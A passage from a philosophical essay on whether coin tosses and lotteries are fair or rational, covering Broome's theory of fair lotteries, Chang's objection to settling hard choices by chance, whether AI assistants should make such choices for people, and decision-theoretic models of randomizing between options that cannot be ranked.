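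Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, agrees that a chance gives a claim some satisfaction but thinks that Broome gives it too much weight. For Lazenby, chances matter only when choosing between options whose outcomes are equally fair. On this view, the coin toss between patients with equal claims is still justified, because it is no fairer for one of them to get the kidney than the other, but the lottery at 51 to 49 is not, because giving the kidney to the patient with the stronger claim is the fairer outcome.

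This deals with the little finger, but it lets a difference of two hundredths decide who gets the kidney. It also assumes the hospital can measure such differences. Jain and colleagues point out that in practice the scores are predictions, and that two models of similar accuracy can give different predictions for the same person. A hospital that cannot tell whose claim is stronger could toss a coin without rejecting Lazenby's ordering. But it would then be tossing the coin partly out of ignorance, and Broome wants lotteries to be fair even when the decider knows everything relevant.

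Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that anyone has a duty to hold a lottery, even between two people in mortal danger with equal claims. He argues against the idea that a chance of a good can stand in for the good itself. If several hungry people each receive a can opener and one of them then receives the only can of food, each has a reason to want an opener. But those who go hungry are no better off than if the winner had received both things at once. Henning thinks chances are similar. Suppose a rescuer will either toss a coin between you and someone else or save the person already named on a slip of paper, and you think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. Your prospects are the same either way. Treating the coin's 50 per cent chance as a benefit on top of a 50 per cent prospect of survival would count the same thing twice.

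According to Piller, this refutes a different theory, that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal shares of probability. Broome needs only the idea that giving people equal chances is one way of treating their equal claims equally, and this doesn't require chances to be benefits. Piller blames the misunderstanding on the phrase "surrogate satisfaction", which Broome uses both for partly meeting the requirement of fairness and for partly satisfying a person's claim.

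The reply answers Henning's can-opener argument but not another of his arguments. If the purpose of a lottery is to avoid favouritism, many other procedures achieve it. A rescuer could save whoever blinks next, or just pick. A lifeboat captain who has no coin and picks one of two castaways doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. A follower of Broome therefore has to explain why equal treatment requires equal probabilities, when the captain favoured neither person. Henning concedes that the captain has less to offer the loser afterwards, since "You had the same chance" is more consoling than "I saved the other person for no particular reason".

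### What to tell the loser

In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) bases an argument about lotteries on this consolation. The loser should get a true explanation that the result could easily have gone the other way and they could have won. A coin toss makes this explanation true, since a slightly different flick would have reversed the result.

Equal odds do not guarantee that the loser could have won. Suppose exactly one of two claimants was conceived on an even date, nobody knows which, and that person gets the good. The odds are equal as far as anyone knows. But if the loser's parents had conceived a child on another day, that child would almost certainly have had different genes, so it is hard to say that the loser could have won. Spiekermann finds a similar fault in reusing the random numbers from a university admissions lottery decades later. With a different number, the loser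 might have studied in another city, met other friends and partners, and become quite a different person.

If everything is determined in advance, it may seem that no loser could ever have won. Spiekermann answers by defining an objective chance by the widest evidence that is or could be available, and no such evidence would predict the result of a well-made toss. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, sets a weaker standard, on which even a determined draw for a kidney can be fair if nobody lost it for the wrong sort of reason, such as having no friends at the hospital. The two standards can give different results in Henning's example of a coin that everyone reasonably believed to be fair but that turns out to be heavily biased. Castro's test could still be met, because the bias had nothing to do with who the claimants were, but on Spiekermann's view the loser has a complaint.

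Spiekermann's argument compares different lotteries and assumes that the decider already wants to hold one, so it does not establish a duty to hold one. But it does identify something that a lifeboat captain who picks on impulse usually cannot know, which is whether the other castaway could easily have been the one saved.

### When new claimants arrive

Broome's theory also has to cover people whose claims arise after a lottery has been held. In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, Vong (2015) imagines a ship with one lifebuoy and two sailors, A and B, in the water. B wins a fair draw, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in too. On Vong's reading of Broome, A has already had a chance and is excluded, while B, C and D enter a new draw with equal odds. Overall, C and D each have twice the chance that A and B each had, only because they fell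 in later.

Vong separates two kinds of claim. A fair draw satisfies A's claim to a fair procedure, but only rescue can satisfy A's claim to the benefit, so A should be included in the new draw and all four should have equal odds. Broome objected that B's win then counts for nothing. A sailor could win many draws and still drown after losing the last one.

Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, agrees with Broome on this point and supports a repair that he suggested to Vong. Under this repair, A stays out of the second draw, and B enters it with A's share as well as B's own.

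| Second draw | A overall | B overall | C overall | D overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D at equal odds | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four at equal odds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B at 1/2, C and D at 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The repair works for any numbers. If *m* people took part in the first draw and there are now *n* claimants altogether, the first winner should have an *m*/*n* chance of winning the second draw. Each of the original *m* then has an overall chance of (1/*m*) × (*m*/*n*) = 1/*n*, the same as each newcomer's.

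Vong had answered that a winner has a claim to being saved but not to any particular buoy. If B wins a defective buoy and the captain then finds a good one, it would be absurd for B to complain about receiving the good one. Le Blevennec reverses the example. If B wins the good buoy and the captain throws the defective one instead, B has a fair complaint, even though B survives. This suggests that winning creates a claim to the particular buoy, and that B's only reason not to complain in Vong's version is that the swap is an improvement.

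### A career has no claim to be chosen

Broome's account of fairness does not give someone torn between law and art a reason to toss a coin. A claim is a duty owed to someone. The person may owe something to their family or to themselves, but they owe nothing to either career, so choosing one is not unfair to the other.

Applying the theory to careers anyway leads to absurd results. If two equal claims cannot both be satisfied, the perfectly fair response is to satisfy neither, so the fairest way to treat law and art would be to take up neither. Repeated draws also show that the theory does not fit careers. If the person tosses a coin, gets art, and then receives an offer to train as a teacher, they can start again with three equal options or stop using the coin. The result of the toss is not a victory that anyone has to respect, as the sailor's win in the first draw was.

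Broome's argument for lotteries rests on equal claims, not on reasons running out. Broome regards apparent incomparability as vagueness and does not base the fairness of lotteries on it. A doctor who knew everything about two patients with equal claims would still have Broome's reason to toss a coin, because tossing it treats them equally. With five people on one side and one on the other, a coin is fair even though the reasons clearly favour one side. In a choice between careers in law and art, the reasons may have run out, but there are no competing claimants. Henning holds that a person can simply pick between options that are on a par or incommensurable, and Broome's theory provides no objection to doing so with careers.

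People's claims can also be hard to rank. One patient may need the kidney more urgently while the other has waited much longer. Vong, following Derek Parfit, allows that there may be no truth about how strong some claims are relative to others, in which case no odds would be exactly proportional to them. Where claims can be compared roughly, Piller suggests a range of odds. If one person would lose an arm and another a finger, the first might be given a chance of anywhere from 75 to 98 per cent, and the decider could pick a figure from that range at random before holding the lottery. If neither claim is stronger but the claims fail the small-improvement test, they are not equal either, so "treat equal claims equally" does not settle whether to use an even toss, though one seems natural.

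### Authors, sellers and applicants

Some options belong to people who want them to be chosen. A novel has no claim to be read, and although its author may hope for readers, that hope doesn't create a claim. A reader who chooses one novel therefore owes nothing to the other novelists. Someone who distributes opportunities may owe more. Jain and colleagues note that the best candidate for a job has no claim to work at a company without vacancies, but may have one once there is an opening. A shop that charges sellers for a place in its catalogue plausibly owes them some consideration too, and similar reasoning can support giving listed items equal exposure.

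Research funders already use lotteries among people with such claims. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), funders including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have drawn lots with equal odds among all proposals above a quality threshold. The paper warns that such a draw can fund a weak proposal and reject one that is clearly better. Broome's theory supports this warning for a different reason, which is that equal odds are fair only between claims of roughly equal strength. Hedden and Raghavan note that if the ideal odds between two candidates are 90 to 10, giving the job outright to the stronger one comes closer to the ideal than a toss at 50 to 50. An adviser who gives every applicant the same chance can therefore appeal to Broome only after checking that their claims are similar in strength.

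Jain and colleagues propose a compromise in which the strongest claimants receive the good outright and a weighted lottery decides among those near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records, using a model's predictions to decide which quarter of people should receive help. Without any lottery, about 63 per cent of those selected stayed out of work for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery near the cut-off reduced this figure by only 0.8 per cent.

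Jain and colleagues also argue that lotteries help people whom every decision-maker would otherwise reject. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people will go without one whatever method the firms use. The disagreement comes partly from their models. A candidate who gets a job leaves the pool in Hedden and Raghavan's model, while the same person can win repeatedly in Jain and colleagues' simulations. Recommendations are more like the simulations, because an AI assistant can name the same novelist to every reader who asks. Giving other authors a chance can therefore spread the benefit among more people.

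The assistant also has to serve the reader. If one novel would suit the reader better, that is a reason to recommend it, and this reason may outweigh fairness to the authors, just as the greater good does when a rescuer can save five. If several novels cannot be ranked for the reader, choosing among them by lottery does not give the reader a worse book, and it gives each author a chance. Whether the authors have any claim to that chance depends on their dealings with whoever runs the assistant. A company that takes their money to promote their books owes them more than a company they have never dealt with.

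## The argument that hard choices should not be settled by a coin

Elster and Henning allow a person to toss a coin when neither of two careers is better, and nothing in Broome's theory of fairness forbids it. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that when two careers are on a par, the fact that they are on a par never makes it permissible to let a coin settle the choice. She counts many familiar hard choices as cases of parity, such as whether to live in the country or the city and whether to become a physician or an architect. If she is right, someone who tosses a coin between law and art may be making a mistake, even if the coin is fair and nobody else has a claim.

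### A response for each relation

In *Hard Choices*, Chang matches each way that two options can compare with a fitting response.

| How the two careers compare | Fitting response | Does the comparison permit a coin? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Choose the better one | No |
| They are equally good | Pick either | Yes |
| They are incomparable | Plump for either | Yes, but not as an exercise of rational agency |
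| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one | No |

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary choice, picking and plumping. Someone who picks takes an option for the reasons in its favour, although the other option has equally good ones. A shopper who picks one of two identical tins of soup still takes it because they want soup. Someone who plumps takes an option for no reason. Hard choices do not usually feel like plumping, since a person who becomes a lawyer can generally name something that drew them, such as financial security. Chang concludes that hard choices are not between incomparable options. If they were, some of the most important decisions in a life would lie outside reason.

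Options on a par differ in ways that matter, as lemon sorbet and apple pie do. But a choice can matter even when nobody has a better way of making it than flipping a coin, so Chang's argument against the coin depends on there being a better way.

### Commitment and drifting

Chang thinks committing to an option is better than flipping a coin. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts that do not depend on a person's will, from will-based reasons, which people create themselves. Suppose the given reasons leave law and art on a par, and a person commits to the independence of an artist's life. That independence now gives them an additional reason to choose art, which someone else with the same talents and offers might not have. With this reason, they may have most reason to become an artist.

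Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense doesn't need another person to accept it. It also doesn't bind the future, and it lapses when the person can no longer stand behind it. People can't commit themselves to just anything. For example, nobody can create a reason to commit murder this way, because will-based reasons come into play only after the given reasons have left the options on a par.

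Chang supports the idea partly by appeal to freedom. If all reasons were given, a rational person could only discover what to do and would have no part in determining it. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, explains why many philosophers resist the idea. Promising someone £10 creates a new fact, the promise, which gives you a reason to pay. But a commitment to art is supposed to change the force of the facts about art without changing the facts themselves. Elson's more ordinary explanation is that reasons depend on desires, which change with reflection and experience. Both accounts can explain why people often care more about a career once they have devoted themselves to it.

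A person who doesn't commit can drift, which means deliberately taking an option for some consideration in its favour without putting oneself behind it. Someone might drift into law because it is safe or will please their parents, and Chang remarks that law schools are full of drifters. She considers drifting rational, since it goes against none of the given reasons. But in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she said "that would be a shame" about people drifting instead of committing.

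This is a problem for the ban on coins. Neither a drifter nor a coin-tosser uses the power to commit, yet Chang accepts only the drifter's response. She could reply that the drifter acts on an existing reason and the coin-tosser doesn't. But a coin-tosser can use the coin just to decide which career's attractions to act on and then, if it lands on law, choose law for its security. Choosing law because it was the path of least resistance doesn't seem much more rational than that.

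A person can also toss a coin to pick an option and then commit to it. If the coin lands on art, they can put themselves wholeheartedly behind an artist's life. Nothing in Chang's account seems to prevent this, because a commitment depends only on the person's will and not on how the option came to their attention. She gives the example of committing to a life with George, until now only a casual fling. The commitment would still have to settle the choice, because the toss itself would create no reason to choose art, and a person who could not stand behind the result would be free to ignore it.

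### Small choices and outside grounds

The ban is also limited. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says only that tossing a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other. Other considerations, such as saving time, are extrinsic. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang imagines a primary school teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. If the teacher arbitrarily picks Timmy's, that does not settle how the paintings compare, but low stakes or a lack of time can still be a good reason to choose an answer.

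This matters for trivial choices, because Chang considers a choice hard based on how the options compare, however little depends on the result. *Hard Choices* includes hairstyles and toaster ovens among the possible examples. At lunch with the interviewer from Cherwell, Chang applied the idea to chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, and the article rejects a coin flip even there. Without the qualification, that is hard to believe. Elson describes two bunches of bananas at the same price, one bigger and the other in slightly better condition, and points out that comparing them with a notebook and scales would be irrational. Committing oneself to the bigger bunch would be just as excessive. With the qualification, the shopper can toss a coin because the choice isn't worth more time.

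The same exception can apply to careers. If both offers expire tonight, or months of indecision are making the person ill, the person has extrinsic grounds for tossing a coin. Elster's reasons for using lotteries, such as saving deliberation and being honest about the limits of reason, are also independent of how the options compare, as is Stone's aim of keeping out bad reasons. Elster and Stone could accept that parity alone never justifies tossing a coin and still recommend a toss for their own reasons. They would disagree with Chang only if she held that losing the opportunity to commit outweighs those reasons, which it might in the choice of a career.

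### The same choice under four explanations

Much of the remaining dispute is about why the options cannot be ranked. Elster defends lotteries for options that nobody can reliably compare, and Chang agrees that a coin is permissible when options really are incomparable, but she denies that careers in law and art usually are. Whether the person may settle the choice with a coin therefore depends on why neither career seems better.

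If ignorance is what makes a choice hard, tossing a coin can be reasonable. Chang compares a choice full of uncertainty to one between two black boxes, though this is an extreme case because people can often look inside one box first. In her 2012 paper, Chang argues that if the relevant facts about careers were always out of reach, people might as well toss a coin instead of agonizing. But she thinks people can often become "practically certain" about a choice, meaning confident enough to act given the stakes. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, but with the same confidence about a gas stove, you might turn back. If people can be this sure that neither career is better and that the two aren't equal, the choice is hard for some reason other than ignorance.

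Broome's explanation is vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, describe the kind of arrangement he uses, in which churches are lined up in order of impressiveness and each is compared with Stonehenge. Churches at one end are clearly less impressive than Stonehenge and those at the other end are clearly more impressive, but for some in the middle it is indeterminate which is more impressive. A line of legal careers with rising salaries could be compared with one artistic career in the same way. If the original legal career and the slightly better-paid version both fall in the middle zone, the raise does not make law better than art, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects.

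Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, quotes Broome's advice that in such cases we "must simply decide without the guidance of reason". Elson gives an argument for a permissive rule. If it is indeterminate whether law or art is the best career, and every other career is clearly worse, then no critic can point to the one you didn't choose and be determinately right that you should have chosen it. This seems to permit tossing a coin to decide between them.

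The vagueness account limits what a person may do over a series of choices. Suppose a coin toss selects art over a legal career with a bonus, and the person is then offered the same legal career without the bonus. If they switch, they end up with something worse than they could have had at the start. No single way of making "better career" precise ranks both art above law with the bonus and law without the bonus above art. Broome concludes that someone who makes both choices "necessarily does something wrong", as Chang quotes him. Under the vagueness account, a person may toss a coin once but may not toss again for each new offer. Chang disagrees, because she thinks the freedom to change direction, even at some loss, is part of a rational life and that the vagueness account wrongly implies that using it is a mistake.

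Chang also argues that an arbitrary decision about a word removes vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to be settled. But if we declare that law is the better career, the question of how law and art really compare is still open. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder". It may be a good argument against Broome, but it has little force against a coin toss, because someone who tosses a coin can take the winning career without declaring it better and leave the comparison open.

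Another argument for parity is that people usually keep deliberating after they conclude that neither option is better. Elson notes that most people choosing between two houses they cannot rank would not roll a die. Chang takes this continued deliberation as a sign that they are creating reasons. Elson explains it by the benefits of further thought and the effort it takes. Elson once kept searching for travel insurance after finding what looked like the best policy, then bought that policy anyway. The extra search brought reassurance. With a mortgage at stake, it makes sense to check again, whatever makes the choice hard. Vagueness is also puzzling, and that alone may make people hesitate.

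Raz thinks that the options are incomparable, but that reason still rules out worse alternatives and leaves the rest "rationally eligible", so the person has sufficient reason to take any of them. The will then selects one. According to Chang, Raz says that if you have a banana and a pear and want the banana, taking the pear would be "irrational". This implies that someone with no leaning towards law or art could toss a coin without going against reason, but someone who wants to be an artist could not sensibly follow a coin that lands on law.

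Chang objects that Raz may be counting the same thing twice. If the appeal of the banana matters, it should have counted from the beginning, and perhaps the banana was better all along. If it doesn't matter, bringing it in later changes the question. A sceptic could make a similar complaint about commitment, since the independence of an artist's life was already among the given reasons before the person committed. The reply in *Hard Choices* is that one fact can be two reasons if it gets its force from two sources, the world and the will. This will persuade only those who already accept that the will can be such a source.

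### Boot's reply

Boot thinks the choice between Raz's diagnosis and Chang's makes no practical difference, just as a different explanation of an untreatable disease doesn't make it curable. Reason can require an option because it is better, or show that two options are equal, so that it doesn't matter which one the person takes. When neither is better and they aren't equal, reason permits both but can't guide the choice between them. Boot points out that this is true whether we call the options incomparable or on a par, and that in both cases the person has to fall back on the will.

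He also attacks Chang's argument that such options are comparable in the first place. Take three careers with scores for salary and working environment:

- Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment.
- Career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment.
- Career C scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment.

Career B is better than career C in both salary and environment, so they are easy to compare. As with the line of sculptors, Chang raises C's salary one point at a time until it becomes A, and concludes that A and B are comparable too. But once C's salary passes 5, C pays more than B and still has a worse environment. Comparing them now requires a trade-off, and the dispute is over whether anyone can make it. Chang had required the argument to start with a pair that already involves a trade-off. Boot answers that calling such a pair comparable assumes what the argument is meant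 to prove, unless one of the differences is small enough to ignore.

Chang can answer the practical objection by pointing to commitment, which gives the person a new reason. But if people can commit to one of two options on a par, they seem equally able to commit to one of two incomparable options. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that people make promises and binding decisions in many kinds of situations, including those where one option was already better. Chang can reserve commitment for parity only if she is right that people cannot rationally choose between incomparable options, and Raz denies that claim.

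Boot's reply therefore weakens the case for a special rule about parity, but it isn't a defence of tossing a coin. Boot insists that unranked options differ from equal ones because, when options are unranked, reasoning can't establish that it doesn't matter which one the person takes. Someone could accept Boot's whole argument and still think that committing to a career is a better response than tossing a coin, whatever the right explanation of the choice.

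### Machines that face hard choices

Chang applies the argument to machines because she expects them to make many decisions for people. Some technologists want machines to inform human decisions but never make them. Chang considers such a ban unenforceable and too late, since algorithms already decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She would rather make decision-making machines safer by getting them to recognize hard choices. The relation between a machine's options permits it to flip a coin in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but not when the options are on a par.

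A machine that faces a hard choice should turn to a human. In a lecture at Oxford in February 2025, Chang said that aligning machines with human values requires human input in hard choices (reported in Cheng, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*). If an assistant correctly predicts that you would commit to art and enrols you in art school, you have not yet committed to art yourself, so you have not created the reason that would make it the right choice for you. This proposal works only if machines can detect hard choices.

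In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws the stronger conclusion that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Machine learning uses an objective function, which scores how good each result is with a single number, so any two results either tie or one scores higher. Suppose careers in law and art get the same score because neither is better. A slightly better-paid legal career would then score higher than the career in art, which contradicts the judgment that the raise doesn't settle the choice. An objective function therefore can't represent options that are on a par.

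Goodman uses this against the proposal that AI should learn people's values by observing their choices. If Alice takes apple pie instead of lemon sorbet, a system built on the standard model infers that she finds the pie at least as good, but she may consider them on a par. And if she creates a reason by committing to one option, observing her earlier behaviour could not have revealed that reason.

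The mathematical point is sound, but it doesn't establish that AI can't handle hard choices. A training score can measure the quality of a system's answers, and the answer "neither career is better for you" can receive the highest score. A program can also store a ranking with gaps. Goodman's better argument is that even a system that represented parity perfectly would lack the authority to commit to a career on somebody else's behalf.

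Goodman illustrates the limit with a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. It could recommend men and women at the same rate, or it could recommend suitable men and suitable women at the same rate. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions generally cannot all hold at once, even approximately. Goodman concludes that certain definitions are on a par and that people have to commit to one of them. The proof shows that designers must give something up, but it doesn't establish that the definitions are on a par, because one could be clearly better for a particular job. Goodman is also harsher than Chang about drifting, and cites Hannah Arendt's view that the true moral issue lay with people who went along with the Nazis without conviction.

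Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots cannot commit, but they doubt that humans can easily do it for them. If a designer programs a robot always to prefer option P to option R, the robot no longer treats this as a hard choice, but it may face a new one when somebody offers a slightly improved R. Leaving the decision to the user could mean that a delivery robot has to stop and phone its owner. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting that the robot might treat both options as good enough and flip a coin. That seems right for two delivery routes, even on Chang's view, since saving the owner a phone call is an extrinsic ground for flipping, but it is a poor model for advice about careers.

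### Whether the ban binds an adviser

Only the person choosing between law and art can commit to living the resulting life, which gives an adviser such as an AI assistant a reason not to settle the choice for them. This reason applies equally whether the assistant flips a coin or confidently recommends law because its training left it leaning that way. In the Cherwell interview, Chang compares assistants with such leanings to well-meaning parents with a fixed idea of what their child should become. Medicine may be a good career, but a child who always follows their parents' plan becomes the person the parents wanted. An assistant that hid a coin flip and presented the result as advice would have a similar effect.

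Chang's argument does not forbid an assistant from describing both careers and using a coin only to decide which to describe first, because this does not settle the choice. If the person asks the assistant to toss a coin to choose between the careers, the person still has to decide whether to follow the result. The ban then applies mainly to the person, who may have extrinsic grounds for an exception. An honest assistant could report the result and add that it reflects no judgment about which career is better.

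The assistant usually can't tell whether two careers are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked, and philosophers have not agreed on how to tell. It doesn't need to know, because describing the careers and leaving the choice to the person is permissible in all three cases, while using a coin is open to objection in at least one. The drawback is that someone who wanted the decision made for them still has to make it. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* bases whether to delegate a choice on its structure rather than its stakes. But stakes and urgency do seem relevant to whether handing a choice back is worth the trouble.

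Chang's argument fits choices made on behalf of other people less well. Boot points out that an arbitrary personal choice can at least help to form someone's identity, whereas a public body often has no collective will to express. If a hospital official must choose between two patients with comparable but different needs, the losing patient could reasonably ask why the official's personal commitment should decide who gets the kidney. Broome's requirement of fairness may then be an extrinsic reason to hold a lottery. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that the responsibility gaps left by autonomous machines are sometimes welcome. A gap that spares someone a terrible choice between two patients could be one of these, but someone choosing a career has a stronger reason to want the decision to be their own.

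## What decision theory says about randomizing without a full ranking

Chang's objection to tossing a coin applies only if the careers are on a par. Decision theorists can study the toss without settling why the careers are unranked. They only need a way to represent two options when neither is better and they are not equally good, and they usually do this with several scales of value at once.

### Several scales instead of one

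Suppose that security and independence both matter in a career, and that a reasonable person could weigh them in more than one way. Each permissible weighting gives a scale on which every career has a score. One career is better than another only if it scores higher on every permissible scale. If law scores higher on one scale and art on another, the two are unranked. A modest raise improves law's score on every scale, but art can still score higher on the scale that favours it. The two careers can therefore remain unranked after the raise, so the model fits the small-improvement test.

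*Hard Choices Made Harder*, by Doody, lists Isaac Levi and Amartya Sen among the theorists who represent a person's preferences by a set of scales in roughly this way. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, uses orderings instead of scores. For him, one option is better than another if it comes higher in every ordering a person may permissibly have, and two options are on a par if a person may permissibly prefer either. This notion of parity is thinner than Chang's because it doesn't involve commitment. A designer could also give an AI system several scales, which would avoid Goodman's problem with a single objective function.

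### What a coin adds

Let A and B again be the legal and artistic careers, and let C be a compromise, such as a salaried job in graphic design. One permissible scale gives more weight to security and the other to independence.

| Option | Security scale | Independence scale | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B (art) | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| C (design) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

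The coin's scores are averages, so an even chance of 10 or 4 scores 7. Averaging assumes more than a ranking, because that chance is worth exactly 7 only if the differences between scores are meaningful.

If the two careers score *a* and *b* on a single scale, a lottery that gives the first with probability *p* has an expected score of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which lies between *a* and *b*. Unless the careers tie, the person would do better to take the higher-scoring one. Icard, in *Why Be Random?*, attributes to standard Bayesian decision theory the rule that people may let a coin decide only when the options look equally attractive. Under this rule, a driver wondering whether to skip a stop sign at an empty intersection should compare the time saved with the risk of a fine, and toss a coin only if they balance.

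That rule is looser when there are two scales. The coin scores lower than A on the security scale and higher on the independence scale, so neither is better. Neither the coin nor B is better than the other, either. If a person may take any option that no alternative beats, they may toss the coin. A stricter rule would permit only options that score highest on at least one scale, and the coin does so on neither. That rule would permit the coin if the person could also use an average of the two scales, because A, B and the coin all score 7 on that average. So even the conclusion that a person may toss the coin depends on a principle about choosing between unranked options.

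The coin toss is better than C, although neither A nor B is, because it scores 7 on both scales and C scores 6. An uneven lottery can also be better than C. If A has probability *p*, the lottery scores 4 + 6*p* on the security scale and 10 − 6*p* on the independence scale, and both scores exceed 6 whenever *p* is between one third and two thirds.

A compromise, where one is available, can be better than tossing a coin. Martin Peterson gives an example in *Ethics in the Gray Area* in which total wellbeing and equality both matter. Giving Alice 99 units of wellbeing and Bob 1 produces the highest total, while giving both nothing produces perfect equality. A coin toss between these two options has an average total of 50 and an average gap of 49. Giving Alice 50 and Bob 49 has a total of 99 and a gap of 1, which is far better than the coin toss in both respects.

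### Before and after the toss

Someone unsure how to weigh security against independence might want an option that does reasonably well on either scale. One rule is to choose the option whose worst score is highest. Law and art each have a worst score of 4, design has 6 and the coin has 7, so the rule ranks the coin above every option the person could choose outright, rather than merely permitting it. People in laboratory experiments often choose such mixtures, though not necessarily for this reason.

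The advantage exists only *ex ante*. Once the coin lands, the person will be a lawyer or an artist, and either career has a worst score of 4. The coin scores 7 if we average the two careers on each scale first and then take the lower average. If we find each career's worst score first and then average those, the coin scores 4 and ranks below design. The rule of maximizing the worst score doesn't specify which step comes first, so anyone who uses it to defend the coin has to explain why the prospect before the toss matters more than the career that follows.

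The rule also makes it hard to accept the result. Suppose the coin lands on law while the design job is still open. Applying the rule again, the person now prefers design to law, by 6 to 4, and prefers another toss to both. They could go on tossing forever. The coin helps only if the result is binding or the person has a reason to stick to a plan they would no longer choose.

Another difficulty is that the rule compares scores across the two scales. Adding 10 to every score on the independence scale doesn't change how the options compare on that scale, but the worst scores become 10 for law, 4 for art, 6 for design and 7 for the coin, so law wins. The rule therefore works only if the two scales share a unit and a zero point, and someone whose values are incommensurable may have neither. The coin is still better than design after the change, because it scores 17 on the independence scale and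 design scores 16.

### Trading in a circle

In Broome's warning about a series of choices, someone swaps law with a bonus (A+) for art (B), and then art for law without the bonus (A). Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, because an exploiter could repeat the two trades and collect a little more each time.

Peterson's *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) uses a money-pump argument against parity. The argument's central premise is that value guides choice, so a person may choose either of two options that are on a par. The paper makes the same argument against a rival view, which places such options in one "clump" of value. Steglich-Petersen (2012), in *Clumps and Pumps*, replies that the argument fails against clumps.

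If you toss a fair coin at each offer, an exploiter can no longer count on your accepting both trades, but you still accept both, and end with A, a quarter of the time. You keep A+ half the time and end with B the remaining quarter. That is better than always accepting, but worse than always refusing, which lets you keep A+.

The protection also wears off. Suppose the exploiter keeps offering whichever trade comes next, and you keep tossing. You avoid the losing pair of trades only if the coin tells you to trade at most once. After *n* offers, the probability that you have made the losing pair at least once is

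1 − (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ.

This is 25 per cent after two offers and about 99 per cent after ten.

*Randomization vs. selection*, an economics paper, likewise shows that systematically randomizing between options a person cannot compare may lead to a chain of losses, and that deliberately selecting one avoids them. For example, if you settle on art and from then on treat it as better than both versions of law, you will swap A+ for B but refuse to swap B for A. Randomizing between equally good options causes no such losses, because if A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B and you would refuse the first trade.

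You could instead follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one you have already turned down. You then can't take A after turning down A+, so you end up with either A+ or B. If you still toss a coin over the first offer, you have an even chance of each, but the rule alone is what keeps you from ending up with A, without the bonus.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, objects that such a rule commits the sunk-cost fallacy. By the time the second offer arrives, A+ is gone, and only the options still available should matter. Neither A nor B is better, so taking A is not a mistake. The mistake was trading away A+, which is better than A. If you know that both offers are coming, you should refuse the first, because accepting could leave you with something worse than A+ and cannot leave you with anything better. This advice also rules out tossing a coin over the first offer.

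Gustafsson then sets a trap for people who are cautious in this way. You hold A and know that four offers will come, one at a time, and that the series ends as soon as you accept one. The offers are A with £1,000 less, A with £2,000 less, B, and finally B with £1,000 less. If you refuse them all, you keep A. To see what a cautious person does, start from the end:

1. At the last offer, A and the reduced B are unranked, so you might take either.
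2. Refusing B at the third offer therefore risks the reduced B and cannot lead to anything better than B. You would accept B.
3. At the second offer, you are in effect choosing between A with £2,000 less and B. These are unranked, so you might take either.
4. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing £2,000 instead of £1,000, and cannot lead to anything better than A with £1,000 less. You accept, and lose £1,000 that you could have kept.

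Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete, which means that a person comparing any two options must either prefer one or be indifferent. If that is right, someone who finds law and art unranked is making a mistake whether or not they toss a coin. But a person who never takes an option worse than one they have turned down avoids this loss too. After refusing the first offer they cannot take the second, and after refusing B they cannot take the reduced B, so they end with A or B. The argument for completeness is therefore only as strong as the claim that past options should not count. Chang would also question whether the loss shows anything irrational, since she thinks people may change direction even when they lose something by doing so.

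### Two boxes and twenty dollars

A single choice between two lotteries can also be puzzling. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raises a puzzle about people whose preferences show the small-improvement pattern, and Doody presents it with two closed boxes. Somebody tossed a fair coin to decide which box got a skiing holiday voucher and which got a beach holiday voucher, then added $20 to the larger box. You can't rank the holidays, even with $20 added to one of them.

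| Coin | Larger box | Regular box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Skiing and $20 | Beach |
| Tails | Beach and $20 | Skiing |

This is the puzzle of opaque sweetening: does rationality require you to prefer the larger box?

Hare thinks the larger box is better. Each box gives you an even chance of each holiday, so anything you can say for the regular box also holds for the larger one, which has $20 as well. Rabinowicz reaches the same answer by first imagining the larger box without the money. The two boxes would then differ only in which holiday goes with heads and which with tails, and since heads and tails are equally likely, the boxes would be equally good. Adding $20 improves the larger box however the coin landed, so it is better than the regular box.

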